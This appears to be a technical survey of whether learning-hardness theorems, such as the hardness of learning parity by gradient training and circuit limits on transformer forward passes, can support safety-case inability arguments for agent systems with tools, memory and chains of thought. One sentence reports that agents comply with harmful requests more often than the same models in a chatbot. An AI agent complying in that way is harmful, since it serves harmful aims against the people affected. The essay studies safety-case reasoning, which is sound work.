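# Learning-hardness arguments for AI safety when the deployed system is an agent, not a single model

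## Learning hardness, inability arguments and agent systems

Learning-hardness arguments for AI safety rest on a result from learning theory that the usual way of training neural networks cannot learn some functions from examples in any feasible time, even though those functions are short and easy to write down. If a dangerous capability depended on such a function, a trained model would presumably lack it, and its developer would have a mathematical reason to call the model safe. But the theorems concern the training of one network, and developers increasingly ship agents, in which a program runs a model repeatedly, executes code for it and stores its notes. The theorems don't settle whether the network's limit also applies to the whole agent.

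Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, built a task on which the two come apart. They picked 10 positions at random in a string of 100 bits and labelled each string by whether it had an odd or an even number of ones at those positions. A learner got 200 labelled strings, without the positions, and had to label new ones. Networks with one to two billion parameters, which the team either trained from scratch on these examples or fine-tuned from existing language models, were right about half the time, as a coin would be. The team then turned to GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI model, and asked it for a program instead of labels. Software ran up to five candidate programs on the half of the examples that the prompt had left out, and kept the best one. When the model had tools to work with, it found the rule and its program got every test label right. Without them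 it scored 50.4%. (The networks that failed were small ones, so the comparison to trust is GPT-5-Thinking with tools against GPT-5-Thinking without.)

### A forward pass and gradient training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the tokens so far through a fixed number of layers and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, an architecture in which each position in the text can use information from earlier positions at every layer. A longer input makes this computation wider, because there are more positions to process at once, but no deeper, so the number of steps that can build on one another stays the same. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the pass as a shallow circuit in *Ceiling of a Task*.

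The weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine what the layers compute. In gradient training, a computer runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones (the loss), and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss over the batch. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this with another batch. So the method makes progress only if a small change to the weights already brings some improvement, and if that improvement shows up in the average. Theorists often study an idealised version, the statistical query learner, which can access its data only through noisy averages.

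A learning-hardness result shows that a given training method needs infeasibly many steps or examples to learn a class of functions. The result may not hold for other training methods. For instance, a function that is infeasible to learn from final answers alone can become easy to learn under intermediate supervision, where training also shows or scores the steps of a solution.

### Parity on three bits

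The standard hard function is parity, the rule in the case above. It gives whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Suppose the input has three bits and the secret subset is bits 1 and 3. The label is 1 if those two bits contain an odd number of ones and 0 if they contain an even number. Bit 2 is irrelevant, but the learner can't know that at the start.

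| Input | True label (bits 1 and 3) | Guess: bit 1 only | Guess: bits 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both guesses share a bit with the secret subset, but each gets only four of the eight labels right, no better than chance. The same is true of every other wrong subset. A learner that has found one of the two bits scores no higher for it, so the average over examples doesn't show which way to move. The Alignment Forum post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* compares this to a treasure hunt with a box that answers "warmer" or "colder" almost entirely at random. With three bits the problem is still trivial, because there are only eight subsets to try, but with 100 bits there are 2^100, or about 10^30.

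Yet comparing the same examples with one another is enough to find the subset. The strings 011 and 111 differ only in bit 1 and have different labels, 1 and 0, so bit 1 counts. The strings 110 and 111 differ only in bit 3 and also have labels 1 and 0, so bit 3 counts. Bit 1 already accounts for the label of 110, so bit 2 does not count. The general method is Gaussian elimination, the standard procedure for solving linear equations, with odd and even in place of ordinary numbers. Kim and Suzuki (2024) point out in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that for d bits it needs on the order of d examples and d³ steps. For 100 bits that is about a million steps, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. Kim and Suzuki also explain that gradient training cannot use this shortcut in their setting, because the model processes each example separately and never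 compares one with another.

### What an agent adds to the forward pass

The bare model is the trained network without tools, memory, a surrounding program or other instances. An agent system is one or more models together with the program, tools, memory and permissions they run with. That program, called the scaffold, prompts the model repeatedly, routes its outputs and executes its tool calls. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

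A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before it answers. Each token takes one forward pass, and each pass can use what the previous passes wrote, so a chain of T tokens allows T sequential passes, while a direct answer gets one. If the model has the secret positions and only needs to compute the label, it can go through the positions one at a time and write down whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Each step then needs only the previous note and one new bit.

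A tool call moves computation entirely outside the network. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes a loop in which the model chooses at each step whether to reply in text or call a tool, which may be a command line, an outside service or another agent. The scaffold runs the call and adds the result to the model's next input. The model needs only to write a few lines of Gaussian elimination, which any linear algebra textbook contains, and send them to an interpreter to find a secret subset. The hardness of training doesn't limit what the interpreter can compute, because the interpreter isn't trained.

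A forward pass also doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever the model worked out is lost unless the system saves the text. Memory can be as simple as a file that the scaffold reads back in, but it lets the system compare last week's examples with today's, and a learner that can compare examples can learn parity.

A second instance of the same model has the same weights, so it adds no new knowledge. It does add more passes, a separate context, and the chance for one copy to check what another proposed. The extra guesses help little with parity, because a thousand copies trying subsets at random would cover only a negligible fraction of the 2^100 possibilities. They help more on tasks where a right answer is easy to recognise and not too rare among the attempts.

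### Representing, learning and performing

Three different claims are easy to confuse here: that the network cannot represent a function, that training does not find it, and that the system cannot perform the task.

A model or system can represent a function if some setting of its weights computes it, whether or not training finds that setting. The range of functions it can represent is its expressivity. Parity is the usual example of the gap between expressivity and learning. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, note that transformers with layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, can represent the parity of a whole input string but fail to learn it in practice. The gap is just as clear for the parity of a secret subset of the input. Someone who is told the subset can write down, by hand, weights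 that compute its parity.

A failed training run is weak evidence about what the network could represent. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes that training may also fail because the model is so big that it overfits its training examples, or because the loss is so rugged that gradient descent never reaches the best weights.

The hardness of learning parity is even weaker evidence about what a system can do. The result applies to a learner that must find a secretly chosen subset by updating its weights on labelled examples. A deployed language model has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and if a user puts the examples in its prompt, it may be able to work out the subset by reasoning, without any change to its weights. The Alignment Forum post makes this point to caution against reading the parity result as a limit on language models' mathematical ability,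 or as a reason to stop worrying about human-level AI.

A limit on what a model can represent also doesn't determine what the system can do. The bounds in He et al. hold for every transformer, regardless of training, but only for a constant number of forward passes. A chain of thought that grows with the problem can exceed them.

### From a hard function to a safe product

Tests are good at showing that a system can do something and poor at showing that it cannot. Bengio and colleagues note that measured performance depends heavily on the particular test examples and prompts, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system is unable to perform some dangerous task. Elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance by prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training, can always stop too soon. A hardness theorem has the attraction that its truth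 does not depend on how hard anybody tried. The argument built on it has four steps:

1. The dangerous capability requires a function F.
2. F is hard to learn by the training method that produced the model.
3. So the model lacks F.
4. So the deployed product lacks the capability.

Suppose a lock opens for any 100-bit code with an even number of ones at certain secret positions, and the feared harm is that an intruder works out the positions from a log of codes that did and did not open it. The capability is then parity learning, and a network that someone trains on the log will stay at chance. As far as the model goes, the argument looks sound. (There is room for dispute even there. Some capabilities have a route that avoids F, and a developer who adds intermediate supervision has changed the training method.)

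Steps 2 and 3 are about a network and how it got its weights, but the conclusion, step 4, is about a product. It follows only if nothing else in the product supplies F. If the product has a code interpreter and the log, it can get the positions almost immediately. This section examines the move from step 3 to step 4.

Inferring an agent's inability from learning hardness does not always fail. Parity is hard to learn by gradient training but easy for an ordinary algorithm, which an agent can run. Other functions, if standard assumptions in complexity theory and cryptography are right, are hard for every efficient algorithm to learn from examples, and an interpreter helps much less with those. Singhal and colleagues included a task of roughly this kind, with labels derived from SHA-256, a public function designed to scramble its input. GPT-5-Thinking stayed at chance on it with or without tools.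 This does not prove inability, because a short program can compute the rule, and an agent that happened to guess the rule would have passed the check on the held-out examples. Still, the inference is much stronger when the problem itself is hard than when it is hard only for the training method, and the parity results concern the training method.

### Inability arguments and safety cases

An inability argument is an argument that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) ask that this hold in any realistic setting, including on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. They distinguish inability arguments from control arguments, which rely on monitoring and other restrictions. The evidence for inability usually comes from tests. A red team looks for ways to cause harm with the system,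 then designs proxy tasks that the system would have to manage before it could carry out those strategies. If the system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, the developer infers that it cannot carry out the strategies. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, develops an inability argument for cyberattacks.

Learning hardness would support the same broad conclusion in a different way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the sample claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". A theorem about one training method does not cover how the system is modified or used. (The same sample counts trained refusals as support, which seems mistaken, because a model that declines a request may be able to carry it out.) Testing also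 has trouble supporting a claim this broad. Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams will probably not discover the best scaffolding for any given task.

Developers would present an inability argument as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress that a safety case must establish an outcome, not just list the tests a developer ran, and that it starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. A safety case also holds only within its declared scope.

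That scope sets the system boundary, which separates what a safety claim covers from what it leaves out. A hardness theorem may bear directly on a claim about the weights alone, but a claim about the product also covers the interpreter, the stored examples and the other instances. For agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the wider view. It reports that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models are in a chatbot, and concludes that their prompts, tools and environment need safe design too. The illustrative safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch makes some allowance for what developers may later build around a model, with a buffer for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting. Once the gains exceed the buffer, the developer has to prepare a new case.

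## Theorems on what gradient training fails to learn

In the parity theorem, the learner never looks at an individual example. It adjusts the weights of a network, and everything it knows about the data comes from an oracle that supplies the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the average loss changes with it. The oracle's answers may be slightly wrong. Kim and Suzuki, who take the theorem from Wies and colleagues, set it up as follows:

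- The inputs are random strings of d bits. The label is the parity of the bits at k secret positions, which nature picks at random.
- The network can be anything differentiable, as long as its gradients are no larger than some polynomial in d.
- The oracle's errors are at most of order e^(−d/3). For 100 bits that is around 10^(−15).
- The learner may query the oracle only polynomially many times, that is, at most d³ times or some other fixed power of d.

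Then there is an oracle of this kind for which every learner ends with a test error of at least 1/2 minus a term of order e^(−d), except with probability of order e^(−d/3). This holds for any architecture and any starting weights.

This version averages the loss over all possible strings, but a real training run has a finite sample, so Kim and Suzuki prove a second version for n examples, with k proportional to d. The guarantee is about as strong as before if n is exponential in d, but only polynomial if n is polynomial. The provable hardness grows with the amount of data because different parities look slightly correlated on a small sample, and the proof can then exclude less. At practical sizes the polynomial version is weak. In one setting Kim and Suzuki work out, with 100 bits and 10^30 examples, it guarantees only that the learner needs more than about 100 queries, ignoring constants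 and logarithms.

### Why the gradient hardly depends on the secret

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so their product averages to zero when the labels are +1 and −1. In this sense, they are uncorrelated.

With squared error as the loss, the gradient has two parts. One depends only on the network. The other, the only part that depends on the secret, is the correlation between the target and the change in the network's output when a weight moves a little. No function can correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with one another. Similarly, the squared components of an arrow of length 1 along perpendicular axes add up to 1, so if there are many axes, most of the components must be small. Averaged over all possible secrets, the squared correlation is therefore at most the squared size of the gradient of the network's output, divided by the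 number of secrets.

There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose 10 secret positions among 100 bits, so the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically at most one four-millionth the size of the network's own gradient. With 50 secret positions, it is about one part in 3 × 10^14.

An oracle that may make errors of this size can give the same answer for nearly every secret: the average of the gradients for all of them. It has to answer more accurately only for the few secrets whose gradients lie further from that average. Each query can therefore distinguish only a tiny fraction of the secrets from the rest, and polynomially many queries can't cover them all.

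The failure also occurs without an oracle. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, trained a small network to classify pictures of a 13 × 13 grid by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. Each square was black with probability one half. After up to 80 passes through 1,000 pictures, the network had learned the training set, but it did no better than guessing on new pictures. The sample was large enough for the task, since Gaussian elimination needs only slightly more than 169 examples for 169 squares.

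### What the proof assumes

The secret subset has to be random, since a developer who knew it could set the weights in advance. The theorem rules out learning a subset drawn after the network is in place. If the starting weights are random, the result also covers a typical fixed subset, because all positions are equivalent in a random network. The subset also has to be large. Abbe and Sandon show that noisy gradient descent can learn the parity of k random positions if k stays constant as the strings get longer, but fails if k grows.

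The bits also have to be random. If the data contained many strings with a single 1, a learner could tell directly from each label whether the position of that 1 counts.

The theorem assumes that training scores only the final answer and that the network processes each example separately. The second condition rules out Gaussian elimination. The theorem would not cover a training set in which every item is a long prompt with hundreds of labelled strings, because a single forward pass could then compare the strings.

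The noise condition is the hardest to match with practice. Wies and colleagues stated the theorem for any gradient with errors of the given size. Kim and Suzuki correct this in a footnote, saying that the proof works only for certain adversarial errors, such as those of the oracle above, which are chosen to hide the secret. Nobody adds such errors to a real training run. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual batch-by-batch method, the noise is the difference between the gradient on one example or small batch and the true average gradient. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the formal connection between SGD and the statistical query model "tenuous" for this reason. The noise in SGD depends on the data, so it may carry information about the target.

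### Exact updates and ordinary ones

The gradient on a single example can carry all the information a learner needs. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that SGD on single examples can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity. Their proof uses non-random starting weights that contain no information about the target but make successive updates carry out the steps of another learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. This works even with a modest amount of noise.

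The same paper shows that noisy gradient descent can fail to learn when batches are large. Abbe and Sandon prove that its error is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to (1/m + CP)^(1/4), where m is the batch size and CP is the cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random. For parities on k of n bits, CP is one divided by the number of possible subsets. With very large batches, this term nearly vanishes and the error stays near 1/2, but with m = 1 the bound rules nothing out.

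What SGD can learn depends on the precision of the gradients as well as the batch size. According to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), SGD with any batch size can simulate any efficient algorithm that learns from examples if the gradients are precise enough. It can do no more than a statistical query learner once b × ρ² grows faster than log n, where b is the batch size, ρ the size of the rounding error and n the length of the input. This condition is asymptotic, so numbers are only a rough guide, but for 100 bits and a rounding error of one in a thousand, it would suggest batches of several million examples, and far more at higher precision. It is therefore unclear whether the classical lower bound formally covers how developers train models.

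None of this makes it likely that ordinary training learns parity. Barzilai and Shamir describe Abbe and Sandon's network as "highly synthetic", and their main result is a lower bound for plain SGD with no added noise. The target is a close relative of parity on continuous inputs, a sine wave that oscillates rapidly along one secret direction in d dimensions. They train a two-layer network with ordinary random starting weights, one example at a time. Because the average gradient is almost zero, the updates behave like a random walk. A random walk in many dimensions doesn't line up with any particular direction, so the network doesn't get close enough to the secret one for the gradient to become useful. With high probability, the loss stays almost where it started for exp(d^(1/3)) steps. This holds even if the network is itself made of sine waves and only has to find the right direction.

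This is much closer to practice than the oracle theorem, though still far from a transformer with a modern optimiser. The number of steps is also smaller than it sounds, since exp(d^(1/3)) is only about 22,000 for d = 1,000. Barzilai and Shamir can raise the exponent from 1/3 to anything below 1/2, which makes the number much larger. But the theorem holds only for d above some constant that they don't compute, so it would be difficult to derive a guarantee for a particular model.

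### Training on the steps

A developer can also make parity easy to learn without special starting weights, by training on the intermediate steps. Kim and Suzuki split the parity of k bits into a tree, in which the network computes the parity of pairs of secret bits, then combines the results in pairs until it reaches the answer. Each intermediate result depends on only two earlier values, so for each result the network has to find one pair among roughly d²/2. The useful part of the gradient is then of order 1/d², which is small but not exponentially small.

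Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer trained with teacher forcing learns any such parity in a single update, given slightly more than d² examples. Teacher forcing means that the network predicts each step from the true earlier steps. In another version, the network builds on its own earlier steps. Errors would then accumulate, so Kim and Suzuki add a self-check on random unlabelled strings. If the network gives nearly the same output for all of them at some level of the tree, it has not learned that level, and a filter blanks out everything that depends on it. Training then completes one level per update, so k secret positions take log₂ k updates, or five when k is 32. The loss still compares every intermediate result with the truth, not just the final answer.

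The experiments used 100,000 strings of 64 bits. All the networks ran repeatedly on their own output, which gave them room to write intermediate steps. With 32 secret positions, a network scored only on its final answer during training stayed at chance, and extra layers did not help. Scoring the intermediate results without a self-check reduced the errors in the chain, but the final answer never improved. The networks trained with teacher forcing or the self-check learned the task. Success therefore depended on how training handled the intermediate steps, not just on having room to write them.

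In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) go beyond parity to study any rule that produces one token from the text so far and is run T times, with the last token as the answer. If the learner sees only the answers, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to T in the worst case, but if it sees whole chains, the number grows at most like log T. For a chain of 1,000 steps, that is a factor of 1,000 compared with about ten.

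The difference in computing time is more important here. Joshi and colleagues study a simple rule that adds up recent bits with fixed weights and checks whether the sum passes a threshold. With whole chains, linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. No efficient algorithm of any kind can learn the task from answers alone, under an assumption that follows, for instance, from the security of RSA encryption. Chains therefore help even on a problem harder than parity without noise, which Gaussian elimination can solve from answers alone. They also construct a class of rules that can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The number of examples needed to learn such a rule from chains depends mainly on the length of the program, and the training time is polynomial in how long the program runs.

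Noisy parity is similar. If some of the labels are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails, and the best known algorithm takes about 2^(d/log d) time. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) shows that chains make this problem tractable too, even though the chains are also noisy.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, later proved that when the learner sees whole chains, the number of examples it needs does not have to depend on the chain length T, provided the class of possible rules is not too rich (has finite VC dimension). When the learner sees only the answers, the number can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Li found the best possible number for whole chains, which is also independent of T, but with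 a learner too slow to run. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach that number for binary tokens with a simple method that fits several predictors to random resamples of the chains and has them vote on each token.

These results concern how many examples are needed, assuming error-free chains and a procedure that can find a rule consistent with all of them. They don't show that gradient training of a transformer would find such a rule. Kim and Suzuki show that it does, but only for parity and a simplified one-layer model. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) extends the positive results to reinforcement learning and to a wider family of functions that depend on only a few input bits.

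### Rewards for final answers alone

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning on final answers can teach a model to reason step by step without anyone writing the steps down for it, and that this depends on how hard the training problems are. The data contain only questions and answers, as in the training that the parity theorem covers, but the model writes its own chain of thought and gets a reward if its final answer is right.

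The task has two separate chains of n points each. The model sees all the links, in any order, and a starting point, and has to name the last point on the starting point's chain. Under standard assumptions, one forward pass can't do this for long chains, but a model that writes down one point after another can follow the links. It could also go back and forth for a long time and still reach the right end. The reward is the same either way, because it depends only on the final point.

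The theorem is about a one-layer transformer with a simplified attention mechanism. At the start it has a slight preference for stepping forward over stepping backward, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues think of this as the modest competence that a model brings from pretraining. Suppose that a fixed share c of the training problems start within a constant number of steps of the end. Then after a training time of order n²/(cε²), the model steps forward with probability at least 1 − ε at every point. This also holds for starting points further from the end than any in training. (The proof needs the remaining problems to be long ones, but in the experiments this condition was unnecessary.)

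If every training problem starts at least some fixed fraction of n steps from the end, the model's behaviour stays practically unchanged for a training time exponential in n. Much as with parity, a slightly better step makes almost no difference to the average reward, because on a long route the untrained model almost certainly jumps between the chains at some point and is then equally likely to finish on either. When the start is only two steps from the end, a slightly better step makes a clear difference, and what the model learns there also works on long routes.

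Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on systems of arithmetic equations in which some variables depend on others. They measured accuracy on problems of complexity 15:

| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15, mixed evenly | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10, mixed evenly | 91.6% |

The model in the last row had never trained on a problem as hard as those in the test. But training only on very easy problems didn't work. In a restricted version of the task, the model traced the dependencies backward and then computed the values forward in 98 of 100 correct solutions, although no one had shown it this method. The pattern was the same at complexity 20 for another model, pretrained on worked solutions to easier problems, which scored 43.15% after training on hard problems only and 84.77%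 after training on a mixture.

The experiment supports the positive half of the theory better than the negative half. A model that solves half of the hard problems does not show the kind of failure an inability argument requires. Real problems also vary in difficulty, and a developer who wants a capable model has good reason to include easy ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a related task, also with a reward only for the final state, and describes how training on mixed difficulties moves by itself from easier problems to harder ones.

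Parity over a fixed secret subset has no such easy cases, because the answer for every random string depends on all the secret positions. That may be why Kim and Suzuki's network made no progress when trained on final answers alone, even though it could write intermediate steps.

### Worst-case and typical targets

Language models have learned an enormous range of tasks through gradient training, so parity may be an exception. The theorems allow for this because they apply to a class of targets, as Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. The theorems imply that at least one target in the class is hard for gradient descent, but most of the others may be easy.

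Furman and colleagues studied why some targets are hard to learn, using tree tensor networks, a simplified relative of neural networks that can still represent parity. They prove that, under a condition on the size of the weights, these networks have no bad local minima for any target they can represent, including parity. A bad local minimum is a point where every small change makes the loss worse although much better weights exist elsewhere. Parity seems to be hard to learn because the loss has very flat regions. They examine one point where learning is halfway done, and show that moving a small distance r away from it can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1) for n bits. With 100 bits and r = 0.1, that is 10^(−51) times the constant, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow even though a way down exists.

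A well-shaped loss surface does not guarantee that every target is learnable, so we can't dismiss the hardness results just because deep learning usually succeeds. This does not help classify a given task as learnable or hard, though, and Furman and colleagues leave open which property of practical targets makes them learnable.

Abbe and Sandon's 2018 paper has a plausible suggestion, which is that ordinary targets correlate with simpler ones. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, and that correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network probably responds a little to the colour of that pixel already, so training has somewhere to start. In parity, knowing part of the secret is worth nothing. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, make a related point with mathematics. Every function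 of bits is a weighted sum of parities, and their bound on a transformer's error on new inputs is small if the sum has few terms and each involves few bits. For the parity of a whole string, the bound grows exponentially with length if the model answers directly, but only linearly with a chain of thought. (It is an upper bound, for an idealised learner, so it can't prove that a function is unlearnable.)

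Barzilai and Shamir's results also suggest that most targets are not hard in this way. For targets that depend on a few directions in the input, they show that SGD needs on the order of d^(k−1) steps, where k is the lowest degree of a polynomial that correlates with the target. They note that k is at most 2 for most functions, which makes the bound at most about d steps.

An inability argument therefore depends on showing that a dangerous capability requires a hard function. The developer would have to show that partial competence brings no measurable improvement and that no easier version of the task leads up to the full one. It isn't enough that the capability is complicated or takes people years to acquire. Both conditions seem plausible for recovering a random cryptographic key, but much less plausible for writing malware or planning an experiment, where a half-right attempt is usually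 better than none and textbooks start with easy cases.

### Known and unknown training histories

If a developer has complete records of how a model got its weights, the theorems are most useful for secrets that didn't exist before training, such as the positions in the lock from the previous section. The oracle theorem holds for any starting weights that don't depend on the secret, so it still applies after general pretraining. If someone fine-tunes the model on the log, one example at a time and without intermediate steps, the model will very probably stay at chance, as Singhal and colleagues' fine-tuned models did. The theorem doesn't quite prove this, because it assumes adversarial noise, which differs from the noise in real SGD.

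For a general skill, the developer would have to show much more from the records, including that the training data contained no worked solutions. That is hard to believe of a large collection of web pages and textbooks. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies this situation for parity. The network trains on a mix of sequences that give only the bits and the answer and sequences that also include the intermediate results, followed by reinforcement learning. It can learn parity under these conditions. The developer would also have to rule out rewards on problems of mixed difficulty, since Ran-Milo and colleagues' model learned its method from such rewards without seeing a worked solution.

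If a model's training history is unknown, as it often is for downloaded weights or for a model trained partly on the output of other models, the theorems reveal almost nothing about which skills the weights contain. An earlier owner may have trained the model on complete chains, and in Kim and Suzuki's setting a single such update is enough to teach the skill. A developer who releases weights faces a similar problem, because they cannot know how others will train the model later. Without a complete training history, tests of the model itself are the only evidence of its skills.

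However a model was trained, its weights can't contain a secret that someone draws after the weights are fixed, though the model may still be able to work out the secret from examples in its prompt.

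## Theorems on chains, tools, memory and several instances

What a model can work out from its prompt depends on how many steps it can take in sequence, and in a single forward pass the number of layers fixes that limit. Complexity theorists describe such a computation as a circuit of simple gates that combine bits to produce an answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A shallow circuit can do many operations in parallel but only a few in sequence.

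TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which allows a circuit to count. Merrill and Sabharwal proved, in a result that He and colleagues build on, that one forward pass of a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the transformer stores each number with on the order of log n bits, for inputs of length n. With a constant number of bits, it stays within AC⁰, a weaker class without majority gates. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, gives the same two limits. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) write in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that circuits have become the standard yardstick for transformers because limits on attention and precision translate directly into limits on gates, size and depth.

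TC⁰ includes sorting, multiplication, division and the parity of known positions. But at constant precision, a single pass provably can't compute the parity of many positions, even if its weights contain the list of positions.

Tracking a long series of shuffles seems to lie beyond TC⁰. Suppose five balls lie in a row and the input lists n shuffles, each one of the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Mathematicians call finding the final order of the balls the word problem of the group A₅. Anyone can solve it by noting the order after every shuffle, but nobody knows how to solve it with a TC⁰ circuit, which has constant depth and polynomial size. No such circuit exists if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with log n.

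He and colleagues listed that as an open conjecture in September 2026. In November Anthropic published a machine-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) call complexity theory's most important result of the year so far in *VP ≠ VNP*. But the proof concerns circuits that build polynomials by adding and multiplying, and it doesn't settle whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *Beyond the Black Box* also reports, without relying on a conjecture, that for any fixed L, a transformer with L layers can apply L functions in sequence only if its width grows polynomially with the input.

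### A fixed number of passes

He and colleagues study systems that run the model more than once. They define a constant-pass pipeline as a procedure that gets from input to answer in a fixed number of stages. Each stage takes the input and the results of earlier stages, and runs either one forward pass or another shallow computation, which may be randomized. They prove a lemma that every such pipeline is itself a shallow circuit. The proof replaces each stage with its circuit and joins the circuits together, so their depths and sizes add up. For example, three circuits of depth 50 make one of depth 150, which still doesn't grow with the input.

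A task's ceiling is the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on the task, and no pipeline can exceed this ceiling. The definition has to fix the circuit's depth and size first, because for any one input length a large enough circuit could store all the answers. The result is therefore asymptotic. On a task with a low ceiling, a given pipeline must fail once the inputs are long enough, but the theorem doesn't give that length. If a slightly stronger form of the conjecture holds, the ceiling for the word problem of A₅ is 1/60, the same as guessing.

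A chain of thought that grows with the input isn't a pipeline of this kind. But if someone replaces the model's finished chain with filler, random tokens or a restatement of the question before the model answers, the original chain no longer has any influence. The replacement and the answer then form a two-stage pipeline, so accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained. He and colleagues also prove that no shallow procedure could write a successful chain in the model's place, even approximately. If the distribution of its chains were within η of the model's own, the model could beat the ceiling by at most η.

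They tested this on small transformers trained from scratch. With a chain that gave the running product after each element, the models solved the A₅ problem perfectly at every length up to 128. When they replaced the chain, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Models that then went through reinforcement learning on final answers scored 71–80% at length 32 with the chain and less than 2% without it.

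Other networks were trained with the correct running product at every position but had to answer without a chain. With two layers they could follow about 8 elements, with four about 30 and with eight about 110, so each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of elements. Large language models have many more layers, so a single pass might fail only on long sequences.

The team also gave the shuffling problem in words to Qwen3 models, open-weight language models with up to 32 billion parameters. Without their chains, the models scored at most 3%, even for four elements. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because these models need the chain even for tasks that some other transformer could do without it. A single pass could certainly handle four elements, and the models did just as badly on two other groups whose ceiling is 100%.

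On mathematics benchmarks, the accuracy of four open reasoning models fell by 52 to 82 percentage points when filler replaced their chains. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it fell by 52 to 60 points, to between 13% and 33%. The largest model lost 82 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school competition, and 69 on the 2025 edition. Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, since the sentence with the answer was still intact, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the whole chain. Nobody knows the ceilings of these benchmarks. The losses show that current models rely heavily on their chains and that a test without chains would badly underestimate them, but they don't show that a direct answer is impossible.

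### Votes, critics and loops

If five instances each answer in one pass and the scaffold takes the majority, the result is still a pipeline. So is a system in which one instance proposes an answer, another criticises it and a third decides, provided that each writes only a fixed number of tokens. The ceiling therefore applies to both. It would apply even if the number of voters grew polynomially with the input, because they would work in parallel and a majority gate could count their votes. Filler tokens don't help either, as He and colleagues point out, because they make the computation wider but not deeper.

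The limit no longer applies once the number of sequential passes grows with the size of the problem. In practice most instances in a team write long chains of their own, which is enough to remove the limit whatever the team does with their answers. A developer could try to restore it by capping tokens and calls. A cap of 100,000 tokens is formally a constant, but it corresponds to a circuit 100,000 forward passes deep, and the theorem gives no reason to think that any realistic task is too long for that circuit.

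The same analysis applies to tools. Multiplying two numbers is in TC⁰, so a model that makes a fixed number of calls to a calculator for multiplication stays within that class, though the calculator may still help if the model multiplies badly. A code interpreter can run a loop for as long as the input requires, so a single call can take the system beyond TC⁰.

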